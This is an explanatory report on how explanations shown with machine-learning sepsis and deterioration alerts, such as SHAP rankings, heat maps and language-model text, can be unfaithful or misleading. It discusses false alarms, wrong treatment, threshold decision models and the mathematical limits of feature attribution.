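# Misleading explanations in clinical alerts: how they could cause false alarms and wrong treatment

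## Clinical alerts and the explanations shown with them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, predictions or advice. An alert is a warning the software issues when a patient's data or predicted risk crosses a set threshold. Older alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning when a patient has both a fast pulse and a fever. Newer ones often use a machine learning model, which is trained on thousands of past records to find patterns that preceded an illness and then scores current patients for the same patterns. People can't easily see how such a model reached its score, so many systems also display an explanation, meaning whatever the software shows as the reason for its output.

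Developers add explanations partly to win acceptance. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that clinicians often hesitate to adopt recommendations they cannot interpret. But an explanation may misstate what caused the alert, or state it correctly and still make a mistaken alert convincing. Staff may then treat a patient who does not need treatment, or treat the wrong problem. Sepsis alerts are a good example, because sepsis is hard to diagnose and treatment must start quickly.

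### From patient record to treatment

Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international guideline, define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. They estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The 2016 consensus definition, which *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* repeats, attributes the organ dysfunction to "a dysregulated host response to infection", in which the body's defences go wrong and injure its organs. No single test settles the diagnosis. Blood cultures, which grow microbes from a blood sample, are positive in only 10 to 20% of patients with sepsis. Prescott and colleagues therefore grade sepsis as definite, probable, possible or unlikely, depending largely on how well another illness would explain the findings.

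*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMPOSER, a sepsis model that runs in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego, produces alerts. Every hour the software collects each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines. A neural network turns these into a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the data look too unlike the records the model learned from, perhaps because somebody mistyped a value, the software marks the case as indeterminate, which is meant to reduce false alarms.

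Somebody also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. The San Diego team set theirs to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work, about one in five alerts at that level was correct. When a score crosses the threshold, the software writes it into the patient's record along with the inputs that contributed most. A nurse who opens the chart then sees a pop-up message that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, with those inputs listed. The nurse can reply that there is no suspicion of infection, that tests or treatment are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option more than half the time.

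What the doctor does next follows SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the recommendations as the Society of Critical Care Medicine publishes them:

- take blood cultures, and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen;
- give antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, if sepsis is probable or definite;
- if sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists;
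- give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours if blood flow to the organs is poor, which comes to about two litres for a person of 70 kilograms.

Under the same recommendations, clinicians should keep looking for other diagnoses and stop antibiotics if they find another diagnosis. A convincing explanation could lead them to stop looking too early, either before the first dose of antibiotics or in the days after it.

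### Why a rare condition produces many false alarms

Three numbers measure how well an alert performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what matters to a nurse looking at a pop-up. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have the condition and will not develop it.

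An alert can have good sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong most of the time. When few patients have the condition, even a small error rate among the many who don't have it produces more false alerts than true ones. Prescott and colleagues give a real example from a comparison of screening scores on 221,429 ambulance records. NEWS2, a score that staff calculate from vital signs, had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6%, but a positive predictive value of only 6.5%. Those figures imply that about 17 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The table compares this case with a hypothetical, much better model that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

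| Per 1,000 patients (rounded) | With sepsis | Correct alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 on ambulance records | 17 | 13 | 181 | 6.5% |
| Better model, sepsis in 2% of patients | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Better model, sepsis in 20% of patients | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The last two rows are for the same model and differ only in the patients, so a hospital cannot judge how reliable its alerts are from figures that a developer obtained on a sicker group.

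The number of false sepsis alarms depends on how sepsis is defined. Boussina and colleagues counted patients as septic if their organ function had worsened by a set amount and staff had drawn blood cultures and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If a mistaken alert leads staff to culture and treat a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, such a rule can count the alert as correct. It can also count an alert as false when a doctor's visit was probably worthwhile. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms from a later version of COMPOSER and agreed that 31 of the patients, though they did not have sepsis, had given grounds to suspect a bacterial infection at the time.

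### What the clinician sees

Most explanations come from a separate procedure run on the finished model. The most common result is a ranked list of factors, based on a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins University, does this. The software replaces one measurement, such as the patient's lactate, with the population average and recalculates the risk. A large change means that the measurement mattered to the prediction. After doing this for every input, the software lists the measurements on the screen and puts a star beside the top ones, without showing the contribution numbers. Gambetti and colleagues name SHAP as one of the most widely used methods; it divides the prediction among the inputs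 using a rule from game theory.

The wording shown with an alert can make a stronger or weaker claim. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health that uses 115 inputs and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" (FDA, 2026). The clearance document describes a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to the flag and says staff should not rely on the flag alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis. A busy reader may not give "potentially" much weight.

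For X-rays and other scans, the usual explanation is a heat map laid over the image to mark the parts said to have influenced the prediction. Grad-CAM, which Gambetti and colleagues rank first for images, works backwards from the diagnosis to the network's internal pattern detectors. It weights each detector by how strongly it raised the score for that diagnosis, then colours the places where the heavily weighted detectors responded. A doctor might see a red patch over the lower left lung and the word "pneumonia".

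Software can also show similar past cases. It reduces each patient to a list of numbers, searches the archive for the closest lists, and displays those patients with their outcomes. Which patients count as closest depends on the measure the developer chose. Two patients can match because they share an age and a set of chronic illnesses, even if they have no infection in common.

The newest form of explanation is text from a language model, a system trained on large amounts of writing to produce likely next words. The version of COMPOSER that Shashikumar and colleagues tested uses one when the risk score falls in an uncertain middle band. The language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes and writes an explanation for each. A separate calculator then ranks sepsis against illnesses that resemble it. The alert fires if sepsis is among the top five and the language model has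 also found a suspicion of bacterial infection. The text explains one input to the alert, such as why the system recorded a cough, but not the neural network's score. When that score is above the middle band, the alert fires regardless of what is in the notes.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output. It is plausible if it looks right to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. This distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model it is supposed to explain. The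 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about current language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

Inspecting an explanation does little to show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. A doctor who approves of a list of factors has judged only its plausibility. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe hypothetical software that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, since sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing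 about how the software works.

An unfaithful explanation of a clinical alert could in principle be useful if it looked worse whenever the alert was wrong, but that would need testing before anyone relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the user takes it for the model's real reasoning.

A faithfulness error occurs when an explanation names a factor the model did not use, or omits one that it did. Every short explanation omits something, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test deletes the factors in the explanation and checks whether the model's score falls; another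 keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays about the same. Suppose lactate and blood pressure give a sepsis model much the same information. An explanation that lists only lactate may then do well when the tester keeps lactate alone, but badly when the tester deletes it, because blood pressure still keeps the score high.

### Four combinations of alert and explanation

An alert can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, independently of each other. The cases below are invented.

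An alert can be correct and have a faithful explanation. For example, a 71-year-old man has pneumonia, and the model's score rises because his blood pressure is falling and his lactate is rising. The screen lists both measurements as reasons for the alert. The doctor checks them, agrees with the alert, takes cultures and starts antibiotics.

An alert can be right even when the explanation shown with it misstates what raised the score. For example, a woman has sepsis from an infected gallbladder. Her score rose mainly because her doctor had already ordered a blood culture, but the screen lists her pulse and white cell count. She gets the right treatment, but the doctor takes the alert for an independent second opinion when it largely reflects the doctor's own order. This fault in the model is realistic. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a widely used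 sepsis model from the records company Epic "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology".

Explanations of a correct alert can also disagree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed intensive care staff a correct warning of deterioration with three ranked factors from each of two explanation methods. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. The second list may still be faithful, since a model may predict a fall in blood pressure from other factors. However, two lists this different are unlikely to both be complete explanations of the same prediction.

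An explanation can faithfully report why a model raised a false alarm and still mislead the doctor. Suppose a man is bleeding from a stomach ulcer. The model scores him as high risk for sepsis because he has a fast pulse, low blood pressure and raised lactate, and the screen lists all three findings. The doctor confirms each one at the bedside and feels surer of sepsis, though blood loss would produce the same findings. The doctor starts antibiotics and delays calling the endoscopy team.

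Even a perfect explanation method would not have prevented this. The list correctly shows why the score was high, but the doctor needs to know whether infection or something else made the findings abnormal, and a list of the findings cannot show that.

An unfaithful explanation, which misreports what drove the score, can make a false alarm look real. For example, a woman takes steroids for arthritis, which have raised her white cell count. A loose sensor records a breathing rate of 44, which pushes her score over the alert threshold. The screen lists her white cell count as the main reason. That looks like infection, so the doctor orders antibiotics. A faithful explanation would have listed the breathing rate first, and the doctor would have seen that she was breathing calmly and that the reading was wrong. Faithful explanations protect patients best in cases like this, where a clinician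 can easily tell that the measurement behind the score is wrong.

### How staff respond to alerts

Overreliance means accepting the software's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for evidence against it, can lead to overreliance. Some TREWS users worried about this, and one told Henry and colleagues that many people "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

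Alert fatigue is the decline in response to alerts as people receive many that prove unimportant, and a low positive predictive value contributes directly to it. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, lists frequent false alerts and the resulting fatigue among the reasons some professionals gave for distrusting these systems. Duke University Hospital took the problem into account when it designed its own sepsis system. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that experience with an earlier alert had suggested fatigued frontline staff might be the wrong people to receive another, so the team sent the new alerts to specialist rapid response nurses. An explanation could reduce fatigue by giving a nurse a reason to take the next alert seriously, but a plausible

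 explanation may do so whether or not the patient has sepsis.

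## How a wrong explanation could lead to wrong treatment

An explanation can harm a patient only by changing what staff do. It could lead them to treat someone who doesn't need treatment, focus on the wrong problem, or dismiss a correct warning. Any of these mistakes could come from an unfaithful explanation or from a faithful one that staff misunderstand.

### Making a false alarm convincing

A doctor who receives an alert without an explanation knows only that the software rates the patient as high risk. If most earlier alerts were false, the doctor will probably look for other evidence before treating. An explanation that lists a fast pulse and a raised white cell count makes that search feel less necessary, because the doctor already associates both with infection.

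People tend to look for causes that connect the listed features with the prediction, according to *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022). When the causal story they take from an explanation overlaps with what they already believed, they may give too much weight to evidence that supports their view, which is known as confirmation bias. In experiments reported in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), people agreed with a model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions.

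An explanation can easily match a doctor's intuitions about sepsis, because many other illnesses produce similar findings, as the bleeding ulcer did in the earlier case. Most patients ill enough to set off an alert will have several abnormal results that would look reasonable on a list. The lists for true and false alerts could therefore look equally good, even if every list is faithful.

Written explanations may be even harder to question. In iCliniq's *When Explanations Become Dangerous*, an emergency physician argues that well-structured text can be so persuasive that nobody questions it. This is one doctor's opinion, and the examples concern false reassurance, such as blaming chest pain on a muscle because early tests are normal. But after a false alarm, a paragraph that neatly explains the patient's symptoms could also discourage a doctor from looking for other causes.

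### A true alert that points to the wrong problem

Some alerts warn that a patient is deteriorating without naming a disease, so staff may rely on the explanation to work out what is wrong. In an invented case, a woman's heart failure is getting worse. Her heart pumps too weakly, and fluid is collecting in her lungs. The software correctly warns that she is deteriorating, mainly because her oxygen level is falling and her breathing is getting faster, but the explanation lists low blood pressure first. Low blood pressure often means that a patient needs fluid, so a doctor orders a litre. But hers is low because her heart is failing, and the extra fluid makes her breathing worse. If the list had put her oxygen level first, the doctor might have examined her lungs and given a diuretic, a drug that helps the body get rid of fluid.

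Anyone measuring the alert's accuracy would count this case as a success. A faithful explanation could lead to the same mistake. Even if low blood pressure really had raised the score most, the list wouldn't show why the pressure was low.

*Study Questions Practice of Giving IV Fluids to Heart Failure Patients* reports on research led by Behnood Bikdeli at Yale, in which 11% of heart failure patients received intravenous fluids as well as diuretics. Of those patients, 3.3% died in hospital, compared with 1.8% of those who received only diuretics. More of them also needed critical care (5.7% compared with 3.8%). Doctors may have given fluids to patients who were sicker to begin with, so these figures don't prove that the fluids caused the deaths.

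The risk is less clear if the patient also has sepsis. *Association Between Preexisting Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction and Fluid Administration* found that patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, were less likely to get the recommended fluids if their hearts already pumped weakly. However, receiving the fluids did not change how heart failure related to outcome. The study also notes that excess fluid can lead to mechanical ventilation and death. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, a review, found three studies in which septic patients with heart failure received significantly less fluid, and mixed evidence on how such patients fared. An explanation could therefore mislead in the opposite direction. If it put heart failure at the top of the list for a patient in septic shock, staff might hold back fluid that the patient needed.

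### Mistaking a contribution for a cause

A feature attribution shows how much an input contributed to the prediction, not what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls interpreting attributions as causal effects a "pervasive failure" and lists examples from published papers, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports such claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

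*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a doctor checks for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. A model given both facts assigns the breakfast a negative contribution, because the food accounts for some of the high glucose, which makes diabetes less likely than the glucose alone would suggest. The attribution is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

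The same confusion can arise with much sicker patients. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model*, built a model that predicts whether a patient with septic shock will die within 28 days. It estimated one patient's risk of death at 99.6%. The attribution method SHAP assigned about 21 percentage points of this to a high ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell, and about 20 points to severe anaemia. Wei and colleagues conclude that worsening inflammation and anaemia together drive the patient's risk, but also warn against interpreting SHAP importance as causal importance.

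A doctor who missed the warning might expect a blood transfusion to remove those 20 points. But inflammation can itself cause anaemia, as Wei and colleagues point out, and a transfusion would not treat the inflammation. The SHAP number is not a good reason to transfuse this patient, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

A SHAP contribution also depends on which patients are used for comparison. Another of their patients had a white cell ratio of 9.84, which lowered the predicted risk by about 20 points according to SHAP. This is less reassuring than it might sound, because the comparison was with other patients in septic shock, whose median ratio was above 12. Comparing contributions between patients is also risky. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a heart disease model in which age has a contribution of −0.22 for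 a patient of 43 and zero for a patient of 53. This does not mean that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at an older age, because a SHAP value can also depend on the patient's other features.

Some explanations can easily be mistaken for predictions of what a treatment would do. In a pilot described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" an average of 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness. One commented, "I can tell the patient what to change". But the statement describes how the model's output would change if someone entered a lower cholesterol figure. To learn how much a real reduction would help, a doctor needs evidence from treatment trials.

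Attribution methods can even disagree about whether a factor raises or lowers a prediction. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares two ways of dividing up a heart disease prediction. Cholesterol's interaction with two other measurements raises the predicted risk under one method but lowers it under the other. The paper describes the possible medical consequences as severe, since doctors might treat the wrong factor. That seems overstated for this example, because the whole interaction changed the model's output by only 0.0103. Neither result shows what lowering cholesterol would do for the patient.

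### Dismissing a true alert because its explanation looks odd

Staff may also reject a correct alert because they don't understand the reasons given for it. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which emergency patients would need hospital admission. Some of the explanations fitted clinical reasoning, while others were harder to understand.

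Brown and colleagues give the example of a 97-year-old with a predicted 90% chance of admission. The explanation lists age, blood pressure and a breathing rate of 16 as the main reasons. They describe that rate as elevated, but in their test data the median was 16 among admitted patients and 18 among those sent home. A nurse who noticed an ordinary breathing rate on the list might distrust the whole prediction, even though the patient's age was a good reason for concern. The word "elevated" also shows how readily people can find a medical meaning for a factor that doesn't obviously have one.

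Brown and colleagues add that explanations can be unstable when two inputs are closely related. The contribution may move from one input to the other between patients, or after developers retrain the model. Two similar patients could then get different lists of contributing inputs, and staff might conclude that the alerts are unreliable when only the explanations have changed.

### When is it worth treating?

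Explanations that lead doctors to treat more patients are not necessarily harmful. Untreated sepsis can kill, so it may be worth treating some patients who turn out not to have it. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is expected to do more good than harm. Pauker and Kassirer developed the idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the definitions. B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating does more good than harm on average when:

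p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to:

p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If the two are equal, it is 50%.

Pauker and Kassirer also considered what to do when a further test is available. They used two thresholds for the estimated probability of disease: do nothing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. A wrong explanation that raises a doctor's estimate past the upper threshold therefore also means the patient misses a test that might have revealed the real illness.

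Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula counts the same outcome twice when doctors define the disease by the events that treatment is meant to prevent. For these cases, the researchers treat the diagnosis as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of the event by dividing the harm of treatment by the proportion of events it prevents. For example, if a treatment prevents a fifth of deaths but causes equally serious harm in 2% of patients, it is worthwhile when the risk of death exceeds 10%. For a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much, the threshold doubles to 20%. This version suits alerts that predict death or deterioration, while the original suits alerts for a disease.

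### An example with 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 5% have sepsis. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84% would fire for 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 152 of the other 950. About 21% of alerts would be correct, close to the one in five that COMPOSER's San Diego team found at its chosen threshold.

If adding an explanation makes staff 10 percentage points more likely to treat after any alert, true or false, they treat 4 more patients who have sepsis and about 15 more who don't. The net effect is 4B − 15.2H, where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has sepsis and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. The explanation therefore does more good than harm only if B is more than 3.8 times H.

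If B is 3.8 times H, the treatment threshold is 1/4.8, or 21%, the same as the share of alerts that are correct. The two match because an explanation that encourages treatment equally after true and false alerts is worth having only if staff should treat every patient who triggers an alert. In that case, the hospital could just tell them to.

A better explanation would help staff tell true alerts from false ones. If it made them 10 percentage points more likely to treat after a true alert and 10 points less likely after a false one, they would treat 4 more patients with sepsis and about 15 fewer without it, which is an improvement whatever the values of B and H.

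Suppose the explanation also names the wrong driver for some true alerts, so staff treat the wrong problem in two patients with sepsis whom they would otherwise have treated correctly. Each patient loses the benefit B and suffers the harm of a treatment they didn't need, which the table assumes is equal to H.

| Effect of adding the explanation | Change in patients with sepsis treated for it | Change in patients without sepsis treated for it | Net effect | Does more good than harm if |
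|---|---|---|---|---|
| More treatment after all alerts | +4 | +15.2 | 4B − 15.2H | B > 3.8H |
| More after true alerts, less after false ones | +4 | −15.2 | 4B + 15.2H | always |
| More after all alerts, and two patients treated for the wrong problem | +2 | +15.2 | 2B − 17.2H | B > 8.6H |
| More after true alerts, less after false ones, and two patients treated for the wrong problem | +2 | −15.2 | 2B + 13.2H | always |

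With just two such patients, the benefit of treatment must be more than twice as large for the first kind of explanation to be worthwhile. The second kind remains worthwhile with more errors, but if B is five times H, treating the wrong problem in six of the 40 patients would cancel out its entire gain.

Odd explanations can also make staff less likely to treat. If an explanation lowered the chance of treatment after any alert by 10 percentage points, staff would treat 4 fewer patients with sepsis and avoid about 15 unnecessary treatments. This would do harm overall if B is more than 3.8 times H.

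The ratio of B to H is therefore crucial, but developers don't always estimate it. Wei and colleagues measured net benefit with a standard formula that subtracts a penalty for each false positive, and the penalty depends on the risk threshold. They recommend an alert at a 35% risk of death, which in that formula implies that the benefit of treatment is only about 1.9 times the harm. But they chose 35% to catch more of the patients who would die, and didn't estimate the benefit and harm of treatment separately.

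### Counting the same evidence twice

Clinicians can count the same evidence twice when they read an alert and its explanation. If the software warns of sepsis and the explanation lists a raised lactate, the lactate may seem to be separate evidence of sepsis, even though the software already used it to calculate the score.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this argument in mathematical form. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who has the patient's data and the model's prediction, knows how likely disease is for every combination of the two, and always chooses the best action. The software computes the explanation from the same data and prediction, so once the decision-maker has those, the explanation can't change the probability of disease:

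P(disease | data, prediction, explanation) = P(disease | data, prediction)

The best action therefore stays the same, and the explanation adds nothing.

Doctors can easily count a finding twice when an alert lists it as a reason for the score. Suppose a patient's score is 21%, and 21 of every 100 patients with that score have sepsis. The doctor sees raised lactate on the list and treats it as a new finding that is three times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without. The doctor's estimate of the odds goes from 21:79 to 63:79, which is a probability of 44%. But the score already took the lactate into account, so the probability is still 21%. If the treatment threshold is 30%, the doctor now treats a patient who should be left untreated.

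Counting a lactate result twice is a harder mistake to spot when the screen shows only that an alert has fired. The doctor then knows that the score crossed a threshold but not by how much, so a very high lactate may be a good reason to worry more. But the alert already reflects the lactate, so the doctor should not count it in full again.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that specialists count information twice in this way. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions. Their answers were consistent with treating their own reading and the prediction as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the prediction too little weight, which would partly offset the double counting. The software showed probabilities without explanations, so the study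 supports the general mechanism but does not show that explanations make it worse.

The mathematical argument also doesn't rule out that explanations could help doctors. Guo and colleagues show that even the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has all of the model's inputs. But predictions can still help doctors, who have limited time and can't weigh a hundred measurements in their heads. An explanation might help for the same reason, by drawing attention to a result that the doctor had overlooked.

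Guo and colleagues also tested how much information explanations carried, using chest X-rays and computer-generated explanations that included SHAP values and similar cases. The explanations by themselves added little information beyond what the doctors' decisions already contained. However, the researchers inferred those decisions from written X-ray reports, so the study did not test how doctors respond to explanations.

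A stronger reply to the double-counting argument is that an explanation can give a doctor information about the model, and the doctor may have information about the patient that the model lacks. In the earlier loose-sensor example, the doctor could see that the patient was breathing calmly, so an explanation that listed the breathing rate would have been a reason to disregard the score.

An explanation can help a doctor catch a score based on a faulty reading only if it is faithful to what the model used. Otherwise, even a doctor who reasons correctly can be misled. If the model relied on a faulty reading and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation gives the doctor no reason to doubt the score. If the explanation lists a faulty reading that the model barely used, the doctor could dismiss a warning based on sound measurements.

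The doctor's own knowledge is just as necessary. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that explanations derived from a model cannot help people recognise its errors unless those people know something about the task. The most useful knowledge is something the model lacks, such as the fact that a sensor is loose or that a patient takes steroids. Doctors who can check the listed factors against such knowledge have some chance of treating more patients after true alerts and fewer after false ones. If they can only compare the list with the textbook signs of sepsis, they are more likely to treat more patients after both kinds of alert.

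## Computer tests of feature rankings and heat maps

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without involving patients or clinicians, by changing a model's inputs and observing how its output changes. The results are mixed, partly because researchers measure faithfulness in different ways.

### How SHAP and LIME calculate contributions

SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players in a game. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the contribution of input i in a form equivalent to this:

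φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is added. The first bracket weights each change so that the total is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score.

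A model usually can't run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill in substitute values. Much of the argument about SHAP is over which values to use.

LIME, the other widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most, and displays the weights as the explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that small changes in how the software makes the copies can produce different explanations for the same patient. LIME's numbers also don't add up to the gap between the patient's score and the average score, which makes it harder to notice that something is missing.

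### Two inputs that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a minimal example to show the problem of filling gaps. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, but its output is just x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a patient whose inputs are both 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the SHAP values of the two inputs must add up to 0.5.

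One version, marginal SHAP, fills in a missing input with values from all patients. Another, conditional SHAP, uses values only from patients who match the current patient on the known inputs.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no inputs known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only x2 known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
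| Contribution of x1 | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Contribution of x2 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 |

Conditional and marginal SHAP differ in the third row. Conditional SHAP gives x2 half the credit, although the model never uses it, because knowing x2 tells you x1. It gives x2 some credit even when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through the same model with inputs that don't always match. If they match in 90% of patients, conditional SHAP gives 0.3 to x1 and 0.2 to x2, while marginal SHAP still gives x2 nothing.

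Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is right, since x2 is irrelevant to the model. By that standard, conditional SHAP makes a faithfulness error. But marginal SHAP has to run the model on a patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and no such patient exists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for this reason. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data it learned from.

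Many vital signs and laboratory results are correlated. Systolic blood pressure is the peak pressure in each heartbeat, and mean arterial pressure is the average over the whole beat, so the two rise and fall together. Marginal SHAP may test the model on a patient whose average pressure is higher than the peak. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some of these combinations may be physically impossible, and nobody knows whether the model's output for them means anything. Conditional SHAP avoids such combinations but may list the mean pressure as a reason when the model used only the systolic pressure.

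That swap would probably do no harm, because both numbers point to the same problem, but other swaps matter more. For example, doctors order blood cultures for patients with a fast pulse and a high white cell count, so conditional SHAP could list those findings when the model had relied on the order, as in the earlier gallbladder case. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the marginal version for finding faults in a model, which can show whether the model depends on weight or on body mass index.

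Developers can reduce the ambiguity by removing near-duplicate inputs before they train the model. Rotbei, Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, did this with emergency department data from 11 Spanish hospitals. The remaining inputs may still stand in for the removed ones, so a doctor shouldn't put too much weight on which input from a related group appears on the list.

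### What no ranking can do

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same when a developer retrains the model from a different random starting point, and a complete ranking orders every input without ties.

When two inputs, x1 and x2, are correlated, one model can rely more on x1 and an equally good model more on x2. A faithful ranking must then put x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. A complete ranking can't contain ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

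These rankings measure importance across all patients. A hospital normally runs one fixed model, and a ranking can still be faithful to that model. The problem arises if the listed reasons change when the developer retrains it, as Brown and colleagues also warned. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. They report that this reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. However, unless the hospital runs all of those models together, the average doesn't describe the model that raised the alert.

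An older result applies even when inputs are unrelated. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only the contributions can tell if raising an input slightly would raise or lower the model's output. They studied methods whose contributions add up to the difference between a patient's score and a baseline, and that treat inputs separately when they don't interact. These include SHAP and integrated gradients, which moves the inputs step by step from a baseline to the patient's values and adds up the changes in output.

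When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP contribution is the patient's score minus the average score. A model that uses only temperature might predict high risk for patients who are very cold or very hot. A patient at 35°C would get a positive contribution, even though a slightly higher temperature would lower the predicted risk. A second model could give the same score at 35°C and the same average score, but predict higher risk as temperature rises. The contribution would be the same in both models, so a doctor couldn't tell from it whether a higher temperature would raise or lower the predicted risk.

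Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no one can be sure of doing better than random guessing at this task without further assumptions. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP value is misleading. But the researchers also found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets.

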